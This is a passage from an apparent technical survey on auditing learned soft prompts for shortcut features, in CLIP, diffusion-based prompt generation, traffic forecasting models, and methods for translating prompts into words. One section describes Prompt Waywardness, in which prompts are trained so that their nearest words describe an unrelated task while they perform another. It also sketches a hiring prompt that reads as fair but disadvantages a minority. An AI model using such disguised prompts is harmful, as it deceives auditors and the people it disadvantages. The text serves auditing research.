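Zhou and colleagues introduced CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. The description of class $k$ becomes $[v_1, \dots, v_M, c_k]$, where $c_k$ stands for the class name. Training uses a few labelled pictures per class and adjusts only the vectors $v_m$. The learned vectors raised accuracy on the training classes but lowered it on classes left out of training.

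Accuracy can drop on unseen classes because the training loss contains only the names of the training classes. Gradient descent moves the prompt vectors until the descriptions of those classes separate well, but nothing in the loss limits how the same vectors affect the description of any other class. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the prompt learned a shortcut, such as a background that the training classes share, or simply overfitted to a particular set of names.

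Zhou and colleagues responded with CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt to each picture. A small network computes a vector $\pi(x)$ from the picture and adds it to every prompt vector:

$$v_m(x) = v_m + \pi(x).$$

CoCoOp did better than CoOp on new classes, though somewhat worse on the training classes. But it also makes the prompt depend on the individual input, as a memory pool does. The vector describing the picture includes its background, so the prompt can vary with the background as well as the object.

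### Sampling prompts from a learned distribution

A more recent method generates new prompts from a collection of old ones. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Meta-Prompting and Steering for Generalizable Foundation Model Adaptation*, trained CoOp prompts on eleven image datasets, using half of the classes in each. Training from 40 starting points per dataset gave them 440 prompts of four vectors each. They used these to train a small diffusion model, DMP, to generate such prompts from a list of class names. For a new set of classes, DMP produces a prompt in about a second without any labelled pictures.

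The samples vary in quality, so Sridhar and colleagues steer the process. For each dataset they choose the prompt $x^\star$ with the highest training accuracy. At each of the 50 steps that lead from noise to a finished prompt, they mix it into the current estimate $\hat x_0$:

$$\tilde x_0 = 0.8\,\hat x_0 + 0.2\,x^\star.$$

To test the prompts, the researchers combined the datasets into 55 pairs, so CLIP had to choose among classes from both datasets in a pair, such as kinds of flowers and kinds of aircraft. The table lists the average accuracy. BPL and ProMetaR are earlier methods designed to make prompts generalise better.

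| Accuracy in % | All classes | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 58.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| BPL | 60.8 | 66.3 | 68.7 |
| ProMetaR | 61.2 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| DMP without steering | 61.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| DMP steered by a random training prompt | 62.4 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| DMP steered by the best training prompt | 63.1 | 69.4 | 70.8 |

CoOp scores 65.1% on both training and new classes, but its prompts may not work equally well on both, because the new classes may be easier to tell apart. Measuring how much accuracy a learned prompt loses on new classes requires comparing it with a hand-written prompt on those same classes, and the main tables don't include that comparison.

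Without steering, DMP is no better than ProMetaR on new classes. Steering adds 2.2 points, but steering toward a randomly chosen training prompt gives about three quarters of that gain. When Sridhar and colleagues moved the target in a new random direction at every step, the gain disappeared. The benefit therefore comes largely from keeping the target constant, and less from which prompt is used.

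Another experiment suggests that the class names may not matter much. Sridhar and colleagues used DMP to generate a prompt for Caltech101, a collection of pictures of objects, but replaced 80% of the class names with names from ImageNet. Without steering, the sampled prompt changed considerably, yet accuracy on Caltech101 went from 92.0% to 92.5%. With steering, the prompt hardly changed. DMP may thus produce a prompt that suits many image datasets, rather than one fitted to the listed classes. A useful control would be the plain average of all 440 training prompts, because if it did as well, the diffusion model would be unnecessary for this task.

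The gains also depend on the test. When CLIP had to choose among the classes of all eleven datasets at once, DMP was only slightly ahead of BPL on new classes (78.8% against 78.4%) and behind it on training classes (76.0% against 77.5%). On the pair of EuroSAT (satellite images) and a set of flower pictures, DMP reached 77.8% on new classes and CoOp 59.4%. However, the CoOp prompt for each pair was the average of two separately trained prompts. BPL is a stronger baseline because it was trained on that pair, and it reached 75.1%.

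Sridhar and colleagues also tested broader categories, for example "mammals" after training on individual species. There, DMP beat BPL by 2.4 to 9.4 points.

They prove a guarantee for sampled prompts as well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average task loss of DMP's prompts differs from that of the training prompts by at most

$$L_{\max}\sqrt{2C\tau} + L_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} + o(1),$$

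where $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ is a constant, $\tau$ is here the error of the diffusion model and $n$ is the number of training prompts. With the 40 prompts for one dataset and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 21% of the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is loose. More importantly for an audit, it only promises that new prompts will behave like the old ones. If the old prompts rely on a shortcut, a sampled prompt that meets the guarantee perfectly may rely on it too. Choosing the prompt with the highest training accuracy for steering is no safeguard, because a shortcut raises training accuracy.

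#### New contexts for an image generator

The same method also works with an image generator. Textual Inversion learns a vector for one subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. The user can then put this vector in a written description as if it were the dog's name. In the examples Sridhar and colleagues show, Textual Inversion produced a suitable picture of the dog only for the context "in front of a house". With prompts from DMP, the generator also followed the other descriptions, even though DMP was trained only on prompts for human faces.

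The failure of Textual Inversion looks like overfitting, and it could involve a data shortcut if the vector stored the setting of the photographs along with the dog. The measurements don't show whether it did. For new descriptions, DMP raised the picture-text agreement score from 27.0 to 28.4, but similarity to the original face fell from 0.428 to 0.299. Sridhar and colleagues see the lower similarity as a sign of variety. It could also mean that the prompt contains less information about the person, so the text has more influence on the picture.

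DMP's training data make this quite plausible. The data came from steps 200 to 400 of a 1,000-step training run. Sridhar and colleagues observe that the vector does not yet fully encode the face at that stage. One could check this by stopping Textual Inversion at step 300 and testing that vector on the same descriptions.

### Shortcuts in the background

In image classification, Xu, Xiang and Liang (2025) looked directly for a shortcut that nobody had planted. In *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they studied pictures that show only a background. CLIP should recognise that these contain none of the classes it knows, but it often assigns one anyway. Its class probabilities always add up to one, so it has no built-in way to reject a picture, just as a softmax memory pool always returns a prompt.

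Xu and colleagues' method, OSPCoOp, separates the object in each training picture from the background. It uses these backgrounds to create many pictures without objects and trains the model to treat them as belonging to no class. It also uses the objects' outlines to direct the model's attention away from irrelevant regions. They report that OSPCoOp outperforms existing methods and gives strong results even with a single training picture per class.

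They also built ImageNet-Bg, a test set of pictures with the objects removed. It isolates the suspected cue, the background, much better than a set of new classes does. If a model still confidently predicts "spider" after the spider is removed, the background must have contributed to the prediction, unless the removal left a telltale outline.

Ma and colleagues instead kept the object and changed the background. They asked CLIP to tell spiders from crabs, using an ordinary hand-written prompt. CLIP was right only about 42% of the time on pictures of spiders on a beach, but its accuracy rose to 90% when they removed the beach. CLIP could evidently recognise spiders, but the beach had led it to answer "crab".

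No learned prompt was involved in this failure, which means that the association between beaches and crabs was already in the backbone. The theory section argued that a prompt can activate an association of this kind, and Ma and colleagues use a prompt to suppress it. For each test picture, their method SEraser takes an auxiliary image that shows the suspected cue, such as the background alone. It then adjusts the prompt to minimise

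$$\mathcal{L}_e = \text{KL}\big(\hat P(y \mid x_e)\,\|\,q\big),$$

where $x_e$ is the auxiliary image and $q$ gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the loss is zero when CLIP gives the empty beach a 50% chance of being a spider and a 50% chance of being a crab. CLIP then classifies the original picture with the adjusted prompt. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures described in the previous section, this raised accuracy in the worst group by more than 25%.

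If nobody can mark the background, SEraser can use small patches of the picture or images from another dataset as auxiliary images. These can include part of the object, since the method only discourages CLIP from classifying the picture by that part alone.

Ma and colleagues also warn that test data may not be new to a model trained on a large part of the web. One version of CLIP did exceptionally well on a small variant of ImageNet after its developers had retrained it on ImageNet. Likewise, the "new" classes in the tests of CoOp and DMP are new to the prompt but not necessarily to CLIP. To avoid such leaks, Ma and colleagues propose creating test pictures with unusual combinations, such as camels on grassland and deer in a desert.

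### New cities for traffic models

For the traffic models, "zero-shot" means training used no data from the target dataset, and "few-shot" means it used a small share of that data. Yuan and colleagues tested UniST on three targets: taxi trips in Beijing (TaxiBJ), bicycle use in New York (BikeNYC) and crowds in Nanjing (Crowd). The table lists the mean absolute error, in thousands for Crowd.

| Target | UniST, zero-shot | UniST, 1% of the data | UniST, 10% of the data | UniST, all data | Historical average |
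|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiBJ | 33.1 | 20.62 | 15.18 | 13.95 | 29.82 |
| BikeNYC | 3.63 | 2.72 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 3.43 |
| Crowd | 7.05 | 6.58 | 6.37 | 1.38 | 6.79 |

The last two columns come from forecasts of six time steps. Yuan and colleagues don't state the length of the other forecasts. Six steps seems likely, because UniST's error on TaxiBJ with 10% of the data is lower than its error of 17.95 with all the data when forecasting 64 steps.

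If so, zero-shot UniST had a higher mean absolute error than the historical average on all three targets. The historical average uses past readings from the target city, but UniST's query for the daily rhythm also uses data from previous days. UniST's root mean square error was lower on all three targets, for instance 51.4 against 53.77 on TaxiBJ, so it probably avoids some very large errors but is less accurate on a typical reading.

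Zero-shot UniST beat many models that had trained on data from the target, a result Yuan and colleagues call remarkable. The result depends on the dataset and on how little data those models had. When the nine other models trained on 1% of the data, zero-shot UniST had a lower mean absolute error than all nine on Crowd, eight on BikeNYC and only two on TaxiBJ. BikeNYC covers 60 days of hourly readings, with 70% used for training, so 1% of the training data is about ten examples.

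Similar caution applies to UrbanDiT. Yuan and colleagues tested it zero-shot, without target data, on TaxiBJ and on PopSH, which records the population of different parts of Shanghai. They report that it did better than nearly all the baselines trained on 5% or 1% of the training data. PopSH contains four weeks of hourly readings, 60% of them for training, so 1% is about four examples, too few for most networks to learn anything useful. They plot the zero-shot errors in line charts but don't give exact values.

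#### Whether the city was really new

A dataset that is new to a model can still come from a city the model has seen. UrbanDiT's collection also includes mobility and traffic speeds from Shanghai, and crowds and traffic speeds from Beijing. Yuan and colleagues don't list the training sets for the zero-shot tests. If they removed only the target dataset, UrbanDiT had already learned from other data about the same city.

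These other datasets are from different years, and the grid datasets among them divide the city into different cells, so UrbanDiT couldn't rely on having memorized how busy each cell usually is. But it could have learned when people in Shanghai commute, which would help in Shanghai without showing that the model works in an unfamiliar city.

The overlap is closer for UniST. Its collection includes mobile network usage in Nanjing with the same dates, half-hour intervals and 16 × 20 grid as Crowd, and Yuan and colleagues found similar patterns in the two datasets. For TaxiBJ, the collection includes traffic speeds in Beijing and possibly a second Beijing taxi dataset, TDrive. The appendix places TDrive in New York, but T-Drive is the name of a well-known collection of taxi routes from Beijing.

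UniST also retrieved similar prompts for the crowd and network data from Nanjing, and different ones for taxis in Beijing and traffic speeds in Shenzhen. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts reflect shared patterns. But the two Nanjing datasets also have the same grid and time interval, so the prompts could equally reflect this shared format. Resampling one of the datasets onto a different grid and retrieving its prompts again would help distinguish these explanations.

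How much a good zero-shot score reveals depends on what training left out.

| Left out of training | What a good score would show |
|---|---|
| The last weeks of a dataset | the model works for the same sensors at a later time |
| One dataset, but not others from the same city | it works for new measurements in a familiar city |
| All datasets from one city | it works in a new city, perhaps because the format resembles that of a training city |
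| All datasets from one city, and all others with the same unit, interval or grid size | it works in a new city without relying on any of these cues |

The zero-shot tests of UniST and UrbanDiT belong in the second row if the other datasets from the target city stayed in training. A test for the shortcut in the example of cities A, B and C should follow the fourth row. All these results come from research datasets, so they don't show how often such failures occur in systems that cities use.

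#### New masks

A model can also be tested on a task it wasn't trained on. Yuan and colleagues trained versions of UniST with one of its four kinds of mask left out and tested them on traffic speeds in Chengdu. Without the mask that hides the future, the forecasting error rose from 0.781 to 1.44. Without the mask that hides random patches, the error in filling scattered gaps rose from 0.761 to 1.72. For locations without any data, leaving out the mask that hides whole blocks of the map raised the error from 0.729 to 1.02, while leaving out the mask that hides single locations raised it only to 0.817.

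UniST thus applies what it learned to a new mask only if it was trained on a similar one. UrbanDiT may also produce poor output for unfamiliar masks, but it is a different model and needs to be tested separately.

### What would identify a shortcut

A large error on new data can have several causes besides a shortcut. The new data may be harder to predict, which can be checked by training the same model on them. When UniST is trained on TaxiBJ, its error drops from 33.1 (zero-shot) to 13.95. The Beijing taxi data are fairly predictable, so the zero-shot model is missing something it could have learned.

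A model's errors may also come from a component other than the prompts. Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of UniST, one that represents the position of each patch with fixed sine and cosine waves and one that uses learned vectors. On clean TaxiBJ data, their root mean square errors were almost equal, at 26.84 and 27.02. With strong random noise, the error rose to only 28.76 with fixed waves, but to 43.80 with learned vectors. Both versions have memory pools, so an auditor who saw only the 43.80 result might have blamed the prompts for a weakness in the position encoding.

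To identify a shortcut, the auditor has to change the suspected cue and nothing else, as Ma and colleagues did when they removed the beach. For city C, this means changing the counting unit, as described in the first section. With a diffusion model, the auditor should start the runs before and after the change from the same noise, or compare averages over many runs. If the forecasts barely differ, the error has another cause.

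If they do differ, the next step is to see how much of the error disappears. Let $E_0$ be the zero-shot error, $E_1$ the error after changing the cue, and $E_2$ the error of a model trained on the city's own data. Then

$$S = \frac{E_0 - E_1}{E_0 - E_2}$$

is roughly the share of the avoidable error that the cue explains. Suppose that changing the scale of the TaxiBJ readings lowered UniST's error from 33.1 to 20. (This number is invented, and UniST's rescaling should in fact prevent such an effect.) The share would be 13.1 / 19.15, or 68%, and the rest would need another explanation.

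Running the same comparison with a hand-written prompt and a learned one can indicate where the shortcut comes from. If a frozen CLIP does equally badly on beach pictures with both prompts, and improves equally when the beach is removed, the learned prompt has not added to the shortcut. If the beach has a larger effect with the learned prompt, training the prompt has made the shortcut worse.

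## Translating learned prompts into words

With the tests in the last two sections, an auditor infers a shortcut from a model's outputs. These tests work best when the auditor already suspects a particular cue. Reading the prompt itself would be easier. If the auditor could translate the traffic model's prompt into a sentence such as "large numbers mean an office week", they would find the problem without any data from city C. Researchers have tried several ways to translate language models' prompts. Recent methods often identify the task correctly but are much less reliable at revealing how the model does it, which is what an auditor needs to know.

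### Looking up the nearest words

The simplest method compares each vector $p_i$ of the prompt with the backbone's own token vectors $e_w$ and picks the token with the highest dot product:

$$w_i = \arg\max_w \; p_i \cdot e_w.$$

A prompt of 14 vectors thus becomes a text of 14 tokens, but many different prompts become the same text. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "quiet" at (1, 0) and "busy" at (0, 1). The vectors (0.9, 0.1), (3, 2.9) and (1, −50) all become "quiet" because their first number is larger than their second. They may still affect the backbone in very different ways.

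Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, used this weakness to train prompts that do one task while their nearest words describe another. They added a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$ that keeps the prompt $P$ close to the vectors of a chosen text:

$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}(P) + \frac{\gamma}{m}\,\|P - E(\text{text})\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompt vectors and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty. The backbone was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. All five tasks were classification, such as rating film reviews or sorting news articles by topic. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection.

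Averaged over the five tasks, the nearest words had a 94% overlap with the chosen text, and accuracy was only 1.4% lower than for prompts trained without the penalty. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews although its nearest words were a line of computer code. Choosing a text that described the real task did not help, as accuracy then fell by 1.6%. Larger models lost less accuracy. On one set of film reviews, the loss shrank from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest. Only very short prompts could not be matched closely to the chosen text, with the overlap staying below 60% for prompts of four vectors.

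Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts to mislead, but the nearest words of ordinary prompts are hardly more informative. Zhang and colleagues, who distil experts trained by reinforcement learning into prompts, looked up the nearest words for prompts from six models. Each prompt vector started as the vector of a randomly chosen token. After training, 84% to 100% of the vectors in each model were still closest to their starting token, so the resulting text mostly reflected the random starting tokens.

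In five of the six models, the vectors had nevertheless moved a long way. Their median cosine similarity to the starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The explanation is probably geometric. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in one direction or the other, and even the closest of 100,000 random directions would reach only about 0.07. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.25 to its starting token is therefore likely to stay closer to it than to any other. (Real token vectors aren't spread out at random, so this is only a rough guide.)

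Khashabi and colleagues describe how this could cause harm. A company sells a prompt for ranking job applications. The words nearest to the prompt describe a fair procedure, but the prompt disadvantages a minority. Customers read the words, try the prompt on a few applications, none of which happen to come from that group, and find nothing wrong.

### Blends of words

A prompt vector might correspond to a mixture of words instead of a single one. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, write each prompt vector as a weighted sum,

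$$p \approx \sum_w r_w\, e_w, \qquad r_w \ge 0,$$

and take the words with the largest weights $r_w$ as its description. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and trained three prompt vectors for each classification task.

The existence of such a sum proves little. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and Ju and colleagues allowed the 1,500 most frequent words in each dataset. If the weights could be negative, these words could usually reproduce any vector exactly, even a random one. The researchers therefore added a second loss, which favours words that, when used as prompts on their own, produce outputs from BERT similar to those produced with the learned prompt.

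Ju and colleagues want their descriptions to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the prompt does, and plausible, meaning that they convince a human reader. They tested faithfulness by replacing the learned prompt with the blend. On film reviews, with 100 training examples per class, accuracy was 78.36% with the learned prompt, 75.18% with the blend and 49.86% with the nearest words, which is no better than guessing. On news topics, accuracy dropped further, from 86.46% with the learned prompt to 74.21% with the blend.

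The blends for film reviews contained words such as "taste", "material" and "quality", which are not specific to films. Ju and colleagues suspected that the prompt made BERT rate opinions about anything, not just films. To check this, they ended each test review with an off-topic sentence of the opposite sentiment. Negative reviews got "The food tastes delicious", and positive ones got a complaint that the food was unpalatable.

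With prompts trained on the full dataset, the food sentence lowered accuracy from 86.91% to 2.53%, so BERT was almost always rating the food. Similar sentences about cats and "something dark" lowered it to 9.50% and 3.84%, respectively. The weakness grew with more training data. With only 50 examples per class, the food sentence lowered accuracy from 71.11% to 57.50%.

Here a translation led researchers to a real fault, as an auditor would hope. But the test doesn't confirm that the prompt relies on the listed words, because there was no comparison with an added opinion that avoids them. BERT may instead follow whichever opinion comes last, since the first two prompt vectors come directly after the review, next to the added sentence.

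### Making prompts readable during training

Instead of translating a finished prompt, developers could require it to be readable from the start. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, set two requirements. The prompt must be faithful, so that replacing its vectors with words changes little, and it must be scrutable, meaning that a person can understand the words. To measure scrutability, they use perplexity,

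$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big),$$

where a large version of GPT-2 supplies the probabilities. If it gives each word a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Text that reads naturally should have a low value.

In their main experiment, Patel and colleagues used RLPrompt, a reinforcement-learning method, to search for prompts made of real words, which a small version of GPT-2 used to judge film reviews. They rewarded accuracy and, in some runs, low perplexity.

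| Words in the prompt | Reward | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | accuracy, with a small weight on readability | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | readability only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | accuracy only | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station ... |
| 15 | accuracy, with a small weight on readability | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager ... |

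Rewarding readability lowered accuracy by about ten points, yet the prompts still don't describe the task. Perplexity is a poor measure of whether people can understand a prompt, because "Manager Manager Manager" is easy to predict but meaningless. Faithfulness alone isn't enough either. The first prompt in the table consists entirely of its five words, so no information is lost in translating it, but the words don't explain why it works.

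Patel and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but small models and one measure of readability are too little evidence for that conclusion. On a second task, changing the style of a text, the readable prompts scored only about 10% lower on preserving its content.

Their comparison on yes-or-no questions is harder to interpret. The best learned prompt answered 62% correctly, while a method restricted to real words got 38%, the same as using no prompt. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one method always answered "yes" and the other always "no". The difference may therefore reflect only which answer each method gave.

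Some researchers call methods "interpretable" even when they don't describe prompts in words. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a method that relates the geometric arrangement of the prompt vectors to accuracy. The method may help with training, but it doesn't reveal which cue a prompt uses.

### InSPEcT: using the backbone to describe the prompt

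The nearest-word method looks at each vector separately, before the backbone has processed it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, instead let the backbone process the whole prompt and then write about it. Their method, InSPEcT, has four steps:

1. Run the backbone on the learned prompt and record the internal vectors at its $n$ positions in some layer $\ell$.
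2. Write an ordinary text that lists several other tasks, each with a description and its class names, and end it with $n$ placeholders, each just the letter x.
3. Run the backbone on this text and, in a layer $\ell^*$, replace the vectors at the placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Let the backbone continue the text.

If the backbone treats the inserted vectors as a task description, it should follow the pattern of the examples and write that description in words. For a prompt learned for sorting news articles, one output was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four classes. The description can be longer or shorter than the prompt, whereas the nearest-word method always produces one token per vector.

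Ramati and colleagues tested InSPEcT on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors. They counted how many class names appeared in each description and measured its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every class and had an overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9. Descriptions improved as the prompts became more accurate, and they were also better for longer prompts.

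These results cover four classification tasks. Ramati and colleagues left out a fifth task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, because both the prompts and their descriptions were poor. The published results therefore show how InSPEcT performs on tasks where prompt tuning works well.

#### The SNLI shortcut test

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts in prompts trained on SNLI. Each SNLI example has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in the dataset, such as negations, are known to occur more often with certain answers, so a model can often guess the answer without comparing the sentences.

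The researchers trained ten prompts of 14 vectors from different random starting points and saved each one at several stages over eight passes through the data. This time, they used the text with the placeholders to ask which features the task uses to classify each label. In the answers, they counted words that an earlier study had found to be accidentally linked to each class, up to five per class. For comparison, they also counted the ten most common words in the answers and ten random ones. The accidentally linked words became more frequent from the beginning of training, while both comparison groups became slightly less frequent.

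Ramati and colleagues then checked whether the model's predictions were biased too. For each biased word, they took the examples containing it and compared how often the model predicted the associated class with how often that class was correct. If the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the examples with the word "outside", and the model predicts this for 70% of them, the bias is 5 percentage points.

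Predictions were generally biased towards the associated class when a description contained biased words, while the average bias was about zero when it contained none. A sign test, which compares how often the differences point in each direction, gave a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. This is direct evidence that translating a prompt into words can reveal a shortcut that nobody introduced deliberately.

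The p-value may overstate the certainty, because the saved versions of one prompt resemble each other and aren't independent evidence. It also doesn't measure how large the bias was. Some of the link could come from training, if later versions of a prompt both produce more detailed descriptions and rely more on biased words. Comparing prompts from the same stage of training would rule this out.

Another weakness is that the comparison words come from the generated answers, so they don't show whether a biased word such as "outside" appears just because it is common in SNLI. A better control would be words equally common in SNLI but not linked to any class. The backbone may also recognise the task from the prompt and then fill in features that such tasks often have. The link with biased predictions counts against this, but Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation.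 They suggest editing a description, converting it back into a prompt and checking whether the predictions change.

### A trained translator

InSPEcT uses a backbone that was not trained to describe prompts. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a translator to do this. The translator starts as a copy of the backbone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and learns to write a task's description from its learned prompt of 20 vectors.

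Training a translator takes many learned prompts, each with its own dataset. Kongsomjit and colleagues generated 5,500 small classification datasets, each with five related classes, such as music, films, books, art and software. For a second, more general translator, they used 635 varied language tasks with human-written instructions and kept 96 of these for testing.

On new classification prompts, the translator named 80% of the correct classes on average. InSPEcT named none, even after a search for suitable layers. Its output depends heavily on the choice of $\ell$ and $\ell^*$, which have 1,024 possible combinations in this model. The search covered only a small part of the data because of the computation required. It also needs a known task description to score each combination, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut does not have.

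To test whether the general translator's descriptions were useful, Kongsomjit and colleagues gave them to the backbone as ordinary written prompts. For each task they generated ten descriptions, chose the one that worked best on the training examples, and scored it on new examples by how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The learned prompts averaged about 0.7 and the descriptions 0.22, so the descriptions kept about 32% of the learned prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

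The 32% partly reflects the limits of written instructions. On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only 0.236, so even a correct description of the task loses about two thirds of the learned prompt's performance. Some of this loss may come from format, because a learned prompt can teach the model to answer with exactly the expected words, while a correct answer in a long sentence scores badly. But the 32% also includes whatever the model achieves with a generic prompt that contains no information about the task. About 84% of the descriptions matched or beat the generic prompt.

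Some descriptions were fluent and wrong:

| Actual task | Translator's description |
|---|---|
| Rate film reviews on a five-step scale | Sort sentences into invitations to join a group, calls to share a tweet, and other information |
| Decide whether one sentence could be the result of another | Decide whether the explanation for a plot hole is plausible |
| Choose the better of two options to fill a blank | Choose the correct answer from the given options |

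The third description is nearly right. The second has the correct answer labels, but the translator made up the plot hole. A reader with only the descriptions couldn't tell which of the three to trust.

An accurate description of a prompt doesn't prove that the prompt works well. Kongsomjit and colleagues translated a prompt meant to distinguish pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. The translator named all five classes correctly, but the prompt classified only 41% of the test sentences correctly. Ramati and colleagues, by contrast, found that descriptions became more accurate as the prompts did.

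### A prompt whose effect instructions did not reproduce

Zhang and colleagues examined one mathematics prompt in more detail. It makes a 20-billion-parameter model imitate an expert version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. They had the models answer 100 questions, then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the next token at every position of the same answers. Their measure $G$ is the percentage of the gap between the original model and the expert that a change closes:

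$$G = 100 \cdot \frac{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{tested}}}{D_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{original}}$ is the KL divergence between the expert's probabilities and the original model's, and $D_{\text{tested}}$ is the same divergence for the tested model. $G$ is 0 for the original model and 100 for a model whose probabilities are identical to the expert's, because its divergence is zero.

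The learned prompt reduced the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap, while its random starting vectors had closed only 2%. Training barely changed the vectors' direction (their median similarity to their starting tokens was 0.999), so the nearest words would not have revealed this effect.

The learned prompt made the model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt mainly makes the model check its intermediate results. They then wrote this out as an instruction to question each result before moving on, but it closed only 2.1% of the gap. A longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. Raising the model's reasoning setting from medium to high closed none of the gap.

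Different parts of the answer take different information from the learned prompt, which helps explain why a single instruction falls short. When only the answer's tokens could attend to the prompt, 80% of the prompt's improvement remained. When the researchers also made every answer token receive the same average information from the prompt in one layer, only 28% remained.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt didn't learn "a message that can be put into words", but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They tried only a few instructions on one prompt, and a systematic search might find a better wording. $G$ also depends on matching the expert token by token, so it would hardly rise if an instruction made the model check its work in different words. They don't report how many questions each version answered correctly for this analysis. They did describe the prompt's main effect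 in words, but they worked it out from the model's outputs, not the prompt's vectors.

### Why a harmless description doesn't clear a prompt

Suppose a translator describes the traffic model's prompt as "forecast next week from the last two weeks". This is correct, but it fits both the prompt that uses the weekly rhythm and the one that uses the size of the numbers. The theory section showed that both prompts produce the same forecasts for cities A and B, so we can't use a description that names only the task to distinguish them.

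The translator's training makes this omission almost inevitable, because the correct answer for every prompt is the official description of its task. If one prompt for a task relies on a shortcut and another doesn't, a perfectly trained translator would give both the same description. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned what the task is but not how the prompt solves it. They suggest building new training tasks from known smaller steps, so that the correct description includes the method. Planted shortcuts would suit this approach, because the experimenter knows which cue was available to each prompt and can measure how much the prompt relies on that cue.

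Even a completely faithful description of the prompt can omit the shortcut, because the shortcut may be in the backbone. It was in the backbone when CLIP, given an ordinary hand-written prompt, mistook spiders on a beach for crabs.

With a method like InSPEcT, finding a shortcut in a prompt's description is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose half of a set of prompts rely on a certain shortcut, and it appears in the descriptions of 40% of those prompts and 5% of the others. A mention then raises the probability that a prompt relies on the shortcut from 50% to 89%, while the lack of a mention lowers it only to 39%. These rates are invented, and Ramati and colleagues don't report the real ones. They found that descriptions without biased words went with unbiased predictions on average, so individual prompts could still be biased.

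Using a description as a written prompt, as Kongsomjit and colleagues did, helps check whether it contains real information. But two prompts can reach the same score for different reasons. A stricter test would use inputs on which the suspected rules disagree, such as large numbers with a resort rhythm. If the model generates a quiet Saturday from the learned prompt and a busy one from the description, the description has missed something important. Even if the outputs agree, the backbone may be applying the same shortcut in both cases, so the auditor still needs to change the cue or the prompt and observe the effect.

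### Models that don't produce language

All these methods need a backbone that processes words. UrbanDiT has no vocabulary to search for the nearest word, and it can't generate text about its prompts. Looking up the nearest tokens is possible for some image systems, with the same drawbacks as before, because CoOp and Textual Inversion learn vectors that take the place of words in a text encoder. InSPEcT would not work on these systems because their text encoders can't generate text.

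For a traffic model, the rough equivalent of the nearest word is the nearest traffic pattern. Yuan and colleagues did something similar for UniST by averaging the inputs that gave each memory entry the highest weight. These averages are easy to inspect, but like a plausible description, they can fail to show what an entry responds to. If one entry responds to office rhythms and another to large numbers, the weeks from city A would give both entries the most weight, and both averages would look like an office week.

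One could also train a separate language model to describe UrbanDiT's prompts. The training data would have to pair many prompts with correct descriptions that include both the name of the task and how UrbanDiT uses the prompt.

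## Intervening on prompts: removal, swapping and patching

Because a description can't clear a prompt, an auditor also has to intervene, and each kind of intervention tells the auditor something different.

| Intervention | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| Remove the prompt | whether the model uses it at all |
| Swap it for the prompt of another task or dataset | whether it matters which prompt the model receives |
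| Keep the prompt and change one feature of the input | whether that feature acts through the prompt |
| Patch internal vectors, i.e. overwrite them with vectors from another run | where in the network the prompt has its effect |

### Removing, swapping and holding a prompt

Removing UrbanDiT's prompts raised its error, but the size of such an effect depends on what replaces the prompt. In the theory section's example, a prefix with the value (0, 8) took half of the attention and changed a layer's output from (3, 1) to (1.5, 4.5). Deleting the prefix restores (3, 1). If the auditor instead keeps the prefix's key but replaces its value with an average over many prompts, say (0, 6), the output is (1.5, 3.5), which differs from the output with the original prefix by only (0, −1). Most of the effect of deletion therefore comes from having no prefix, and little from losing this prefix's particular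 content.

A swap avoids this problem because the model always has a prompt. However, any unfamiliar prompt might disturb the output, so the auditor should also swap prompts between two weeks from the same city as a control.

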